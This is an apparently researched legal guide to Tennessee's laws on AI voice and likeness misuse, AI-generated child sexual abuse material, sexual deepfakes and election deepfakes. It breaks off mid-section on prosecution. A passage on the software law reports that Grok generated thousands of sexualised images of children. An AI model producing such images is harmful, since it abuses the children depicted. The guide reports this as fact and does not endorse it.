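# Tennessee's laws on AI-generated sexual images, child abuse material and election deepfakes

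## Which Tennessee law applies to a piece of AI-generated content

Between 2024 and 2026, Tennessee enacted five laws that apply to images, video and audio made or altered with artificial intelligence. Two concern sexual imagery of children, one sexual images of identifiable people, and one political advertising. The fifth and best known, the ELVIS Act, covers the use of a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness without permission. The laws differ in who can act on them, what that party has to prove and how heavy the penalty is, so the first step is to identify which law applies to a piece of content. In most cases, four questions are enough to do that.

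1. Does it show a minor sexually? The offences of sexual exploitation of children apply. Public Chapter 911 of 2024 extended them to AI-generated material, and a 2025 law added offences for the software that produces it.
2. Does it show an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act? The Preventing Deepfake Images Act of 2025 allows both a lawsuit and a prosecution.
3. Is it a political advertisement that shows a candidate doing or saying something the candidate never did or said? The Transparency for Deepfakes in Political Advertising Act of 2026 requires a disclaimer.
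4. Does it use someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness in some other way? That leaves the ELVIS Act.

More than one law can apply to the same content. For example, a sexual deepfake of a candidate in a campaign advertisement would raise the last three questions. A person can also use the ELVIS Act alongside another law, because its remedies are in addition to any others available.

### The five laws and their penalties

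A proposal enters the General Assembly, Tennessee's legislature, as two companion bills with different numbers and sponsors, one in the House (HB) and one in the Senate (SB). Once it becomes law, it receives a public chapter number and its text goes into the Tennessee Code. Prosecutors cannot use a law to charge conduct that came before its effective date. All five laws took effect on 1 July of the year they passed.

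The bill numbers and dates below for the 2024 and 2025 laws come from the enacted text of the ELVIS Act and the AI legislation trackers run by the law firm Orrick and by Ungovr. For the election law, the House sponsor and starting date come from PRIA's *Tennessee HB 1513*, the Senate sponsor from LegiList's *SB 1624* (2026), and the date of passage from LegiPlex's *Tennessee House Bill HB1513* (2026).

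| Law | Bills and lead sponsors | Public chapter or enactment date | In force from | Top penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | HB 2091 (William Lamberth), SB 2096 (Jack Johnson) | Chapter 588 | 1 July 2024 | Class A misdemeanor; civil damages |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | HB 2163 | Chapter 911 | 1 July 2024 | Class B felony |
| Software for making such material | Senate sponsor Ken Yager | 24 April 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Class B felony |
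| Preventing Deepfake Images Act | HB 1299, SB 1346 | Chapter 466 | 1 July 2025 | Felony; civil damages |
| Transparency for Deepfakes in Political Advertising Act | HB 1513 (Jason Zachary), SB 1624 (Becky Duncan Massey) | 26 March 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Class C misdemeanor; civil damages |

Tennessee grades crimes by letter, and the letter sets the range of punishment. The figures here come from the Tennessee District Attorneys General Conference's *Sentencing Matrix* (2025), the chart the state's prosecutors use. "Range I" applies to a standard offender, someone with at most one relevant prior conviction.

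| Class | Full range | Range I | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| B felony | 8 to 30 years | 8 to 12 years | $25,000 |
| C felony | 3 to 15 years | 3 to 6 years | $10,000 |
| D felony | 2 to 12 years | 2 to 4 years | $5,000 |
| E felony | 1 to 6 years | 1 to 2 years | $3,000 |
| A misdemeanor | up to 11 months, 29 days | not applicable | $2,500 |
| C misdemeanor | up to 30 days | not applicable | $50 |

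These figures are still current. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 40-35-111*, a 2026 copy of the governing section, shows no amendment since 2007. However, a particular statute can set a different fine. A Range I offender normally becomes eligible for release after serving 30% of the sentence, but the prosecutors' chart lists sexual exploitation of a minor among the offences that have their own sentencing rules.

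### What the ELVIS Act protects

The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act reworks the Personal Rights Protection Act, which the legislature passed in 1984, largely to stop strangers making money from Elvis Presley's identity (Rodgers, 2025, *All Shook Up*). The 1984 law gave people a right of publicity, meaning control over the use of their name, photograph and likeness, but it applied only to commercial uses such as advertising and did not cover voice. Generative AI made the omission of voice costly for Nashville's music industry. Both houses passed the new Act unanimously, and Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, counted it as the first state deepfake law to go beyond sexual images and elections.

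The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024) gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The law does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence", but it defines a "voice" as any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the real voice or a simulation. Rodgers gives the example of a worker who clones a colleague's voice and passes the recording around the office, where everybody would recognise it.

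The Act creates three grounds for a lawsuit, which Senator Johnson's office confirmed to JD Supra are separate from one another:

- The advertising claim lies against anyone who knowingly uses a name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise goods or services, to raise funds or to solicit donations or purchases.
- The publication claim lies against anyone who makes a voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise the use.
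- The tool claim lies against anyone who distributes software or another technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual", again with knowledge that the person did not authorise it.

The scope of the tool claim is disputed. Rodgers thinks it could apply to AI companies such as OpenAI, and perhaps Google and Facebook, but quotes the clause without the words "particular, identifiable", which are in the enacted text and narrow it considerably. The clause clearly covers a model built to sing as one named artist, but probably not a general image generator that can draw anybody.

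The person imitated or their heirs can sue. The heirs' right lasts ten years after the death, then continues until they go two years without using it commercially. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. A successful plaintiff recovers actual damages and the infringer's profits, and can ask the court for an injunction and the destruction of the material. Members of the armed forces recover triple damages and attorney's fees.

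Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanor under section 47-25-1105 of the Tennessee Code, so a prosecutor can bring a case even if the person imitated does not sue. Rodgers applies this to an episode in Maryland in April 2024, when police arrested a high school athletic director over a fake recording in which the principal seemed to make racist remarks. Maryland had no law specifically on such recordings. The ELVIS Act might have covered the case if it had happened in Tennessee.

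Section 47-25-1107 of the Tennessee Code exempts news and public affairs, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, fleeting or incidental uses, and certain portrayals of real people in films, along with advertisements for any of these. But each exemption applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", whereas the 1984 law exempted news outright. Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, objected that nobody will know how wide the exemptions are until courts work out what the Constitution requires. That seems right. The exemptions can help only a defendant who would win on constitutional grounds anyway, and even that defendant gains little from them.

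Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the ELVIS Act in federal court in Nashville in November 2025 (case 3:25-cv-01373), alleging that the company hired a tribute singer to imitate Cash in a football commercial, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*. The case does not involve AI. Coca-Cola filed its answer on 8 May 2026, denying liability on every count and arguing that the First Amendment bars the claims in whole or in part, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. Preventing advertisements from imitating famous singers is close to the Act's central purpose, so a ruling would probably do more to clarify how the Act applies to voices than to political or sexual images.

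### Why it fits sexual images and campaign deception poorly

Part of the difficulty is that the 2024 amendments did not change the definition of "likeness". The marked-up statute in Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity (2024) still defines it as "the use of an image of an individual for commercial purposes". The publication claim covers a "voice or likeness" and does not mention photographs. If a court applies the definition literally, the claim covers a cloned voice in any setting but a fake picture only in a commercial one. Commentators, however, have tended to read the claim as having no commercial requirement. The law firm Phelps Dunbar, for example, notes that it has no explicit commercial element and warns of tension with the First Amendment.

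Most sexual deepfakes are pictures or silent video, and a former partner or classmate who posts one is rarely selling anything. Without My Consent's *Tennessee*, a legal guide for victims of image abuse, described the same obstacle under the older statute, which required the victim to connect the misuse to a direct benefit for the person responsible. Even a victim who proved that connection would find remedies designed for property, such as lost earnings and the infringer's profits, which are a poor measure of humiliation. The Act also has no provision for threats to publish, and its language about making something available "to the public" is hard to apply to an image sent privately to three people.

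The Act fits campaign deception poorly for different reasons. It gives no claim to the voters who are deceived, and it does not depend on whether the content is false. Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Quartz that a real photograph could break the law if the person distributing it knew that the subject had not authorised the use. Political speech also gets the strongest constitutional protection, and the Act's exemptions include "comment", "satire" and "public affairs". The 2026 election law is narrower. According to the bill summary in BillTrack50's *TN HB1513* (2026), it requires a disclaimer on the advertisement and lets the candidate seek damages if there is none.

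### The Taylor Swift "endorsement" of August 2024

On 18 August 2024 (DFRLab, *Fake it off*, 2024), Donald Trump posted four screenshots on his social network, Truth Social, with the caption "I accept!" One showed an AI-generated Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam above the words "Taylor wants you to vote for Donald Trump" (404 Media, *Swift Could Sue Trump Under State Law for Fake AI Endorsement*). Others showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts. The 19th (2024) found that at least one of those was a real photograph of a supporter at a rally. Swift had not endorsed anyone at that point.

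The ELVIS Act had been in force for seven weeks, and Swift, who lives in Nashville for part of the year, had enough ties to Tennessee to sue there. She has no claim over the pictures of women in the shirts, because they show other people, so the only image left to consider is the Uncle Sam one.

The advertising claim looks weak because the image uses Swift's name and face to seek votes, not to sell a product or raise donations. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a publicity suit was unlikely to succeed for a similar reason, as the post was not commercial. A link to a donation page beneath the picture would have changed the analysis, because the advertising claim also covers fundraising.

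The publication claim is the stronger one. Trump said on Fox Business that other people had generated the images, but that does not defeat the claim, which covers anyone who distributes a likeness as well as whoever made it. The plaintiff must also show that Trump knew Swift had not authorised the use, which is harder. Jin Yoshikawa, an intellectual property lawyer in Tennessee, told Quartz that Trump could "play dumb" about it. Trump's later remark shows that he knew by then that the pictures were artificial, but not what he knew about Swift's permission when he posted them.

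Fishman told Chavez, in *Taylor Swift fake posted by Trump highlights challenges in AI misuse regulation*, that posting the images "certainly seems" to fall under the Act if no exemption applies, and that nobody knows where courts will draw the lines. One screenshot carried a "satire" label, but according to Quartz the label was on a picture of fans, not on the Uncle Sam image. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, in comments carried by the Berkman Klein Center's *Deliberately designed to deceive* (2024), said that a political cartoon no one takes for fact is lawful. That distinction would probably matter most, so a court would have to ask whether a reasonable person could have believed the endorsement was real. Some could have, given that Trump announced he was accepting it.

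The Act's definition of "likeness" may be the biggest obstacle, though none of the experts quoted in these reports raised it. Read literally, the definition covers only commercial uses, and the picture was campaign material, so the claim would fail before a court considered satire or knowledge. A fake recording of Swift's voice with the same message would have avoided that problem. Senator Heidi Campbell, one of the Act's sponsors, urged Swift to bring what would have been its first legal test, but in 2025 Rodgers could still find no Tennessee court that had applied the Act. A prosecutor charging the misdemeanor would face the same gaps with a higher burden of proof. The 2026 election law would not help if the post appeared today, because it protects candidates and Swift was not one.

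### Federal law

No federal measure in force in December 2026 displaces these state laws. The main attempts of the past year to override state AI rules were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it would keep generally applicable law, rules for users and protections for minors. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right to sue over unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. It would preempt future state laws on replicas but not claims that existed on 2 January 2025, and Holland & Knight (2026)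 name the ELVIS Act as one of the laws that would remain in force. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill in June 2026, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported, and it reached the Senate calendar on 24 June but has not passed. On 30 September, Ted Cruz blocked Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee from moving her deepfake bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn's office had said in June that she was negotiating with the White House over a larger package combining NO FAKES with limited preemption of some state laws on AI and child safety, ArcaMax reported.

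## Prosecuting AI-generated child sexual abuse material

Tennessee prosecutors handling a case about an AI-generated sexual image of a child start with offences that date from 1990, which cover possessing, distributing and producing "material" that includes a minor engaged in sexual activity. Public Chapter 911 of 2024 changed only the definition of "material". Public Chapter 257 of 2025 created a separate offence for the software that generates such images. The penalties are fairly easy to work out from the statutes, but it is much harder to say whether Tennessee can punish someone for an image in which no real child appears.

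### What counts as "material"

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 911* (2024) rewrote one item in section 39-17-1002 of the Tennessee Code. "Material" now includes any computer-generated image, "including an image created, adapted, or modified by artificial intelligence". The previous wording, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces as of January 2024, already covered any "computer image, or computer-generated image". An AI image is a computer-generated image, so the amendment mostly removed an argument that defence lawyers might have tried. For the same reason, prosecutors have a reasonable case for bringing charges over AI images from before 1 July 2024.

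The Act defines artificial intelligence in two alternative ways. The first is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, influence its environment without significant human oversight, or learn from experience. The second is a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning or communication. Both include generative AI, which the Act defines as a system that can create new content when a person prompts it. These definitions will probably matter little, because an image made by software that meets neither definition would still be "computer-generated".

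Representative Mary Littleton sponsored the bill, HB 2163, and Senator Dawn White sponsored its companion, SB 2668. LegiScan's *TN HB2163* (2024) records that the House passed the bill 94–0 and the Senate passed an amended version 31–0. The House rejected the amendment, and the Senate then withdrew it and passed the bill again 27–0. Governor Lee signed it on 3 May 2024. Another bill that year, SB 2003, proposed the same change to "material", according to FastDemocracy's *SB 2003* (2024).

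The image must also show "sexual activity" or patently offensive simulated sexual activity, and nudity alone may not be enough. In *State v. Whited* (2016), the Tennessee Supreme Court reversed the production convictions of a man who had secretly filmed his 12-year-old daughter and her friend undressed. The statute then required a "lascivious exhibition" of the body, according to Criminal Legal News. The current definition, in WomensLaw's *39-17-1002. Definitions*, covers an exhibition of a minor's breast, genitals, buttocks, or pubic or rectal area that "can be reasonably construed" as intended for anyone's sexual arousal or gratification, including the defendant's. This standard is easier to meet, but prosecutors still need some evidence of a sexual purpose when an image shows only nudity.

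### The offences and their classes

The definition of "material" applies to all three of the older offences. The table sets them beside the 2025 software offence.

| Offence | What the defendant did | Basic class | When the class rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation of a minor (39-17-1003) | Knowingly possessed the material | D felony | C above 50 images; B above 100 |
| Aggravated sexual exploitation (39-17-1004) | Knowingly promoted, sold, distributed, transported, bought or exchanged it, or possessed it intending to do so | C felony | B above 25 images |
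| Especially aggravated sexual exploitation (39-17-1005) | Knowingly used, assisted or permitted a minor to participate in producing it | B felony | No increase |
| Software offence (Public Chapter 257) | Knowingly possessed, distributed or produced a tool designed to create it | E, C or B felony respectively | No increase |

The possession figures come from FindLaw's January 2024 copy of the statute, *Tennessee Code Title 39. Criminal Offenses § 39-17-1003*. They appear to be current, because Counsel Stack's 2026 copy, *Offense of sexual exploitation of a minor*, lists no amendment after 2013.

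For all three older offences, the state does not have to prove the minor's identity or actual age. To decide whether an image depicts a minor, jurors can consider its title, the physical development of the person shown, the defendant's internet history and expert testimony. A minor's consent is not a defence. Under the text in WomensLaw's *39-17-1004. Aggravated sexual exploitation*, Tennessee can also prosecute someone in another state who distributes material within Tennessee.

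The production offence is a poor fit for a wholly AI-generated image. It requires a minor "to participate" in a performance or in producing the material (WomensLaw, *39-17-1005. Especially aggravated sexual exploitation*), and no child participates in making such an image. If the defendant altered a photograph of a real child, a prosecutor could argue that the defendant "used" the child to produce the material, though the child did nothing and may not have known.

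The distribution offence may fill part of this gap. It applies to anyone who "promotes" the material, which is defined to include "produce" and "manufacture". Under a literal reading, someone who generates an image and never shares it has committed a Class C felony. A defence lawyer would answer that this reading makes the offence overlap heavily with the production offence.

### An example with 60 images

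Suppose police find 60 AI-generated images on an adult's laptop, with no sign that the owner made or shared them. The owner has no criminal record, so the Range I sentences apply. The prosecutor can charge the possession in two ways:

- One count covering all 60 images. Because there are more than 50, this is a Class C felony, with three to six years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.
- Sixty separate counts, one per image. Each is a Class D felony with two to four years. If the judge orders the sentences to run at the same time, the total is two to four years, which is less than the single count could bring. If the judge orders all of them to run one after another, the minimum is 120 years on paper. A judge needs one of the grounds in section 40-35-115 to do that.

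If the owner had sent 30 of the images to someone else, those 30 would support a Class B distribution count, which carries a sentence of 8 to 12 years. For conduct since 1 July 2026, the prosecutor would also have to check Public Chapter 945, a new act on sentencing for offences with multiple minor victims, listed in the State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026).

The kind of image can matter as much as the number. If 40 of the 60 were altered photographs of real children and the other 20 were wholly synthetic, a court might rule that the state cannot punish possession of the 20. The remaining 40 would fall below the threshold, reducing the Class C count to Class D. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to find out where each image came from when the total is near a threshold.

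Prosecutors use these thresholds. A Sullivan County grand jury indicted a former sheriff's deputy on two possession counts involving more than 100 images, according to NewsChannel 5's *Former Washington Co. deputy indicted in TBI child exploitation investigation*. Nothing in the report suggests AI was involved.

### The 2025 law on software

Senator Ken Yager and Representative Littleton sponsored the software law as SB 741 and HB 769. According to PRIA's *Tennessee SB 0741* (2025), it passed the Senate 32–0 and the House 94–0.

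The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 769* (2025), as introduced, applies to any "technology, software, or digital tools" that are "designed for the purpose of" creating this material. It never mentions artificial intelligence. Press reports said the law covers software "specifically designed" to create the material, but the bill's wording is almost certainly final, because PRIA's timeline lists no amendments and a summary of new laws from the Tennessee Courts (2025) also uses "designed for the purpose of".

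Possessing an AI tool for making child sexual abuse material is a Class E felony, distributing one is a Class C felony, and producing one is a Class B felony. The press reported the first two classes correctly, but NewsTalk 98.7's *Legislation Cracking Down on AI-Generated Child Porn Signed into TN Law* wrongly applied the Class B felony to producing the images. A person who makes images with somebody else's software has to be charged under the older offences, or with possessing the tool.

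The main limit on the law is the word "designed". A general-purpose image model can draw landscapes, logos and portraits, and its developer did not design it for the purpose of creating abuse material, even if some users manage to misuse it. The bill lists seven factors for a court to weigh:

1. what the defendant said about the tool's use
2. whether the defendant possessed abuse material
3. any instructions that came with the tool
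4. any descriptive material that came with it
5. how the seller or distributor advertised or offered it
6. whether it has legitimate uses, and how extensive they are
7. expert testimony

The sixth factor protects general-purpose models most clearly. But the first two concern the person holding the tool rather than its design, so a prosecutor could use them to argue that an ordinary image generator becomes an illegal tool in the hands of someone who uses it to create this material. The Tennessee Courts' summary somewhat supports that reading, since it describes the factors as a way to decide whether someone used or possessed a tool "with intent" to create the material.

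The list closely resembles the one in Tennessee's drug paraphernalia statute, and the case law on paraphernalia favours the narrower reading. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court interpreted "designed for use" with illegal drugs as referring to features the manufacturer gave the item. If Tennessee courts follow that approach, the law would cover a product built and marketed for making abuse material, but not a mainstream model.

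That leaves out a lot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days in December 2025 and January 2026, according to the Nashville Banner's *Recent Nashville arrests highlight AI's role in online child sexual exploitation* (2026). The company said in January that Grok would no longer create such images. Other laws may apply to that episode, but Grok is a general-purpose system, and it would be difficult to show that xAI designed it to produce this material.

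The bill also has no exemption for researchers or police who hold such a tool to study it. They would have to rely on the "legitimate uses" factor and on prosecutors' discretion.

xAI is suing Minnesota on First Amendment grounds over AI-generated "nudified" images (Olds, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok sues Minnesota for right to keep 'nudifying' images*). The case may show how courts treat state restrictions on image tools. Tennessee's law would probably be easier to defend than a general restriction on nudification, because it covers only tools designed for sexual images of minors.

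### Wholly synthetic images and the First Amendment

States can ban sexual images of real children even when the images are not legally obscene. The Supreme Court allowed this in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) because making the images harms the child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any child. It struck down a federal ban on pictures that merely appeared to show a minor, finding that such pictures record no crime and their production creates no victim.

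*Ashcroft* left obscene computer-generated material outside the First Amendment's protection. To be obscene, a work must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious value. The Court did not rule on altered pictures of identifiable children, because the challengers had not contested that part of the law, but it observed that such pictures affect the interests of real children. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee held that the First Amendment did not protect a lawyer who had altered stock photographs of two girls into sexual images, and it upheld damages against him.

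The most relevant recent ruling is *United States v. Anderegg*, from a federal court in Wisconsin in February 2025. The defendant was charged under a federal law on obscene images of children, which applies even if the child does not exist. The judge dismissed the charge of possessing AI-generated images, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but allowed the charges of producing and distributing the images to proceed. The government appealed the dismissal. The decision does not bind Tennessee courts, but a defendant in Tennessee could make the same argument.

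Applied to Tennessee's offences, these cases give roughly the following result.

| Type of image | Constitutional position | Strongest Tennessee charge |
|---|---|---|
| Real child, unaltered | Not protected | Any of the three older offences that fits the conduct |
| Real child's photograph altered into a sexual image | Not protected under *Doe v. Boland*; the Supreme Court has not decided | Possession or distribution; production is arguable |
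| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Distribution not protected; private possession at home probably is | Distribution of obscene material, 39-17-1004(b) |
| Wholly synthetic, not obscene | Protected under *Ashcroft* | Probably none |

Section 39-17-1004(b) is the safest charge for synthetic images because it requires the state to prove obscenity. The possession offence does not, so it is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

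The wording is also a problem. The code defines a minor as "any person" under 18, and a defendant can argue that an invented child is not a person. The prosecution can reply that "material" includes drawings and computer-generated images, and that the jury may ask whether an image "represents or depicts" a minor. Both readings are plausible, but courts usually prefer an interpretation that keeps a statute constitutional, and limiting "any person" to real people would do that. The 2024 amendment would still have an effect under that reading, because it would cover photographs of real children that someone had "adapted, or modified" with AI.

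The best argument for revisiting *Ashcroft* is that the technology has changed. In 2002 the government warned that realistic fakes would let defendants claim that real abuse images were computer-made. The majority rejected that argument, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the answer might be different if technology ever made that defence work. The defence is much more believable now. Lower courts must still follow *Ashcroft* until the Supreme Court reconsiders it.

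### Arrests and lawsuits in Tennessee

The known Tennessee cases are recent, and the reports on them describe arrests and charges but no verdicts. The Nashville Banner covered three arrests by Nashville police in 2026:

- In April, police arrested a man on an allegation that he had used Grok to generate images of child sexual abuse some months earlier.
- On 19 August, they announced the arrest of a convicted sex offender, alleging that he had uploaded an AI-generated image to the messaging platform Discord. Discord had reported an account in October 2025 for sending another user a picture of a nude boy that was potentially AI-generated. Detectives traced the account through its internet address.
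- On 20 August, they announced the arrest of a man after Google reported 50 files in one of his accounts and 36 in another. SpaceXAI separately reported that an account connected to him had uploaded 153 files to Grok. The charges so far concern images that were not AI-generated, though police said that more could follow.

The definition of sexual activity matters in the Discord case because the report describes a nude child but no sexual act. In the third case, the class of the offence could depend on how the prosecutor groups the files. The first Google account alone would support only Class D counts, because it holds fifty files and Class C requires "more than fifty". The two accounts together hold 86 files, enough for Class C, and 153 files would be enough for Class B.

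In both August cases, companies reported their own users. The reports reached police through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025. The number of cases police could prosecute probably grew much less than the number of reports, because only about 7,000 of the 2025 reports concerned users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material. More than 30,000 others concerned attempts to generate it.

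Teenagers can face the same charges. The Putnam County Sheriff's Office took two juveniles into custody after a report on 31 August 2026 about images at Cookeville High School, according to *Two Putnam County Juveniles Charged in AI Image Investigation* (Chase, 2026). The office says they used an AI program to turn photographs from the internet into sexual images, then distributed them along with explicit images already on one of their phones. One is charged with one count each of aggravated and especially aggravated sexual exploitation, and the other with two counts of each. If the especially aggravated counts rest on the AI images, the case could test whether altering a child's photograph amounts to using the child in production. The adult sentencing ranges would apply only if the juvenile court transferred the case to adult court.

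None of the three older offences gives the victim a right to sue. Victims who want damages need to sue under another law, such as the Preventing Deepfake Images Act. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act can help them get images removed.

Three Tennessee teenagers have instead sued xAI, the company behind the technology. Their class action, filed in March 2026, alleges that xAI's model powered an app used to make sexual images and videos of them (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). They filed it in California, where xAI has its headquarters, and want to represent what they say are thousands of similar victims (AP, *Tenn. teenagers sue Musk's xAI claiming image-generator made sexually explicit images*). In July, plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined the suit, which expanded to include Stability AI, another developer of image models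 (Michigan Public, 2026). The amended complaint also accuses xAI of failing to share enough information about an alleged perpetrator with the authorities.

The teenagers say the images began as real photographs of them, so *Ashcroft* would give the companies little help. The harder issue is probably how responsible a developer is for what people make with its model through someone else's app.

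## Suing or prosecuting over a sexual deepfake

Before July 2025, Tennessee had no criminal law that fitted the case of an adult whose face had been put on somebody else's naked body. The nearest was unlawful exposure, a 2016 offence aimed at people who share a former partner's intimate pictures. According to the text in WomensLaw's *39-17-318. Unlawful exposure; image*, the offence covers an image only if someone "photographed or recorded" it on the understanding that it would stay private. A deepfake doesn't qualify, because nobody photographs it and the person shown has no such understanding with anyone.

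Victims could already sue under general tort law. *Legal Remedies Available to Victims of "Revenge Porn" and Other Non-Consensual Pornography* (Horwitz, 2024) lists claims for emotional distress, invasion of privacy and defamation. Some of these claims are hard to apply to a deepfake. A claim for disclosing private facts requires the disclosed information to be true, and defamation is harder to prove if the person posting the image admits it is fake.

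In 2024 Representative Jason Powell and Senator Jeff Yarbro tried to close the gap in the criminal law with *House Bill 1964* and its companion, SB 2003. The bill would have extended the offence of unlawful exposure to any intimate image of an identifiable person "created or modified" with software, AI or editing tools. That part never became law, and Counsel Stack lists no 2024 amendment to the offence. The bill's other half, on child abuse material, became law through Public Chapter 911.

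The record is clearer for SB 1912, a separate bill proposing the same extension. The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended it in February 2024, but the finance committee kept postponing it and last scheduled it for 23 April, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1912* (2024). BillTrack50's *TN SB1912* (2024) lists it as dead on 25 April, when the session ended. No recorded vote defeated it, but cost is a plausible reason it stalled, since finance committees review bills that would add to state spending, such as the cost of imprisonment. HB 433 and SB 404 proposed the extension again in January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Tennessee Code Annotated Title 39 concerning computer generated images* (2025), but the legislature wrote a new law instead.

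### How the Preventing Deepfake Images Act passed

Powell and Yarbro introduced the new bill as HB 1299 and SB 1346. Its best-known supporter was Bree Smith, formerly chief meteorologist at NewsChannel 5 in Nashville. In March 2025 she told a House subcommittee that fake accounts were putting her face on semi-nude bodies and in fabricated videos to get money from her viewers. One viewer received videos in which she seemed to promise sexual acts and ask for money for a two-night hotel stay, according to The Tennessean's *Bree Smith said she's the victim of a semi-nude deepfake* (2025). Her employer and the social media companies had told her nothing could be done.

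The subcommittee approved the bill 7–0. On 31 March William Lamberth, the Republican majority leader, replaced Powell, a Democrat, as sponsor of the House version, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1299* (2025). Powell stayed on as a co-sponsor. The Senate passed the bill 32–0 and the House 94–0, and Governor Lee signed it on 9 May, according to Open States' *SB 1346* (2025). The Tennessean's *After Bree Smith testimony, legislature passes bill battling 'intimate' deep fakes online* (2025) called Smith the main driver of the legislation.

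The details below combine the bill as filed on 31 March, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Preventing Deepfake Images Act* (2025), with the one amendment that passed. According to LegiList's *SB 1346* (2025), the amendment required a disclosure to be intentional and widened the protection for online services. The House withdrew its own amendment.

### Which images it covers

Both the civil claim and the felony depend on the term "intimate digital depiction", which covers a realistic image made or altered by any "digital manipulation". The Act also defines "deepfakes" as AI-made or AI-altered media, but neither the claim nor the felony uses that word, so a victim does not have to prove that anyone used AI. A skilful composite made in ordinary photo-editing software counts. A crude cartoon is probably not realistic enough to qualify.

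The image must appear to show one of three things: an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple; sexual fluids on or from the person's body; or sexually explicit conduct. A face, a birthmark or a name posted beside the picture can make someone identifiable. The definition doesn't cover sound alone, so a case over a fake sexual audio recording would have to rely on the ELVIS Act or general tort law.

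The Act also does not cover underwear pictures unless they show sexual conduct. Some of the fakes Smith described were "semi-nude", and it would cover those only if they exposed one of the listed body parts. Unlawful exposure has a wider definition, which includes buttocks and body parts visible through thin clothing, but it does not apply to fabricated images.

### Bringing a lawsuit

The person shown can sue anyone who intentionally discloses the image without their consent and who knows, or recklessly disregards, that they haven't consented. A guardian, relative or other suitable person can sue on behalf of someone who is under 18, incapacitated or dead. "Disclose" includes transferring an image or making it accessible, so a person who forwards a deepfake can be as liable as the person who made it. The person shown has no claim against someone who makes a deepfake but keeps it private.

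Consent is hard for a defendant to establish because it must be in a plain-language written agreement that the person signed voluntarily and that includes a general description of the image. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its disclosure. The defendant could still argue that they honestly believed they had permission, because the plaintiff must prove knowledge or recklessness.

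A successful plaintiff can recover:

- whatever money the defendant made from the image
- either actual damages, including for emotional distress, or a fixed $150,000
- punitive damages
- legal costs, including reasonable attorney's fees

The bill lists punitive damages separately from the $150,000, although LegiList's summary presents them as an alternative. The fixed sum is the most useful item for many victims because they do not have to put a dollar amount on their humiliation. It appears to apply once per lawsuit, however many images there are.

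The Act sets no deadline for suing, and although its caption mentions Title 28 of the Tennessee Code, it doesn't change the time limits there. A court would have to choose which general limit applies. The safe assumption is one year, the limit for personal injuries and statutory penalties. A victim may have two years if prosecutors bring charges over the same conduct.

Plaintiffs can ask to use a pseudonym and to have the judge hear sensitive matters in private. They can also seek an immediate restraining order. Tennessee's procedural rules let a judge grant one before hearing from the defendant if a sworn statement shows immediate and irreparable harm. Horwitz describes a 2021 case in Davidson County, which covers Nashville, in which a woman sued a former partner and his later girlfriend over real sexual videos. The restraining order has the same date as the complaint. The girlfriend accepted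 liability two weeks later and agreed to pay $1,500, according to the court's *Memorandum and Final Judgment*. The $150,000 option did not yet exist.

The Act bars lawsuits over disclosures made in good faith to police, in legal proceedings or to help the person shown. A friend who sends the victim a copy as a warning is therefore protected from being sued. The Act has no exception for news, art or satire.

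Online services are not liable for content that someone else provides, or for removing images in good faith. So in practice the victim has to find the person who posted the image, which may be impossible if the account is anonymous or foreign. It is less clear whether the protection covers a company whose own model generates and posts the image, because the company itself could count as the provider.

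### Bringing a prosecution

The felony covers disclosing an intimate digital depiction, threatening to disclose one, or soliciting its disclosure. The state can prove the required state of mind in either of two ways:

1. The defendant intended to harass, annoy, threaten or alarm the person shown, or to substantially harm their finances or reputation.
2. The defendant knew that the disclosure would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm, or recklessly disregarded that risk.

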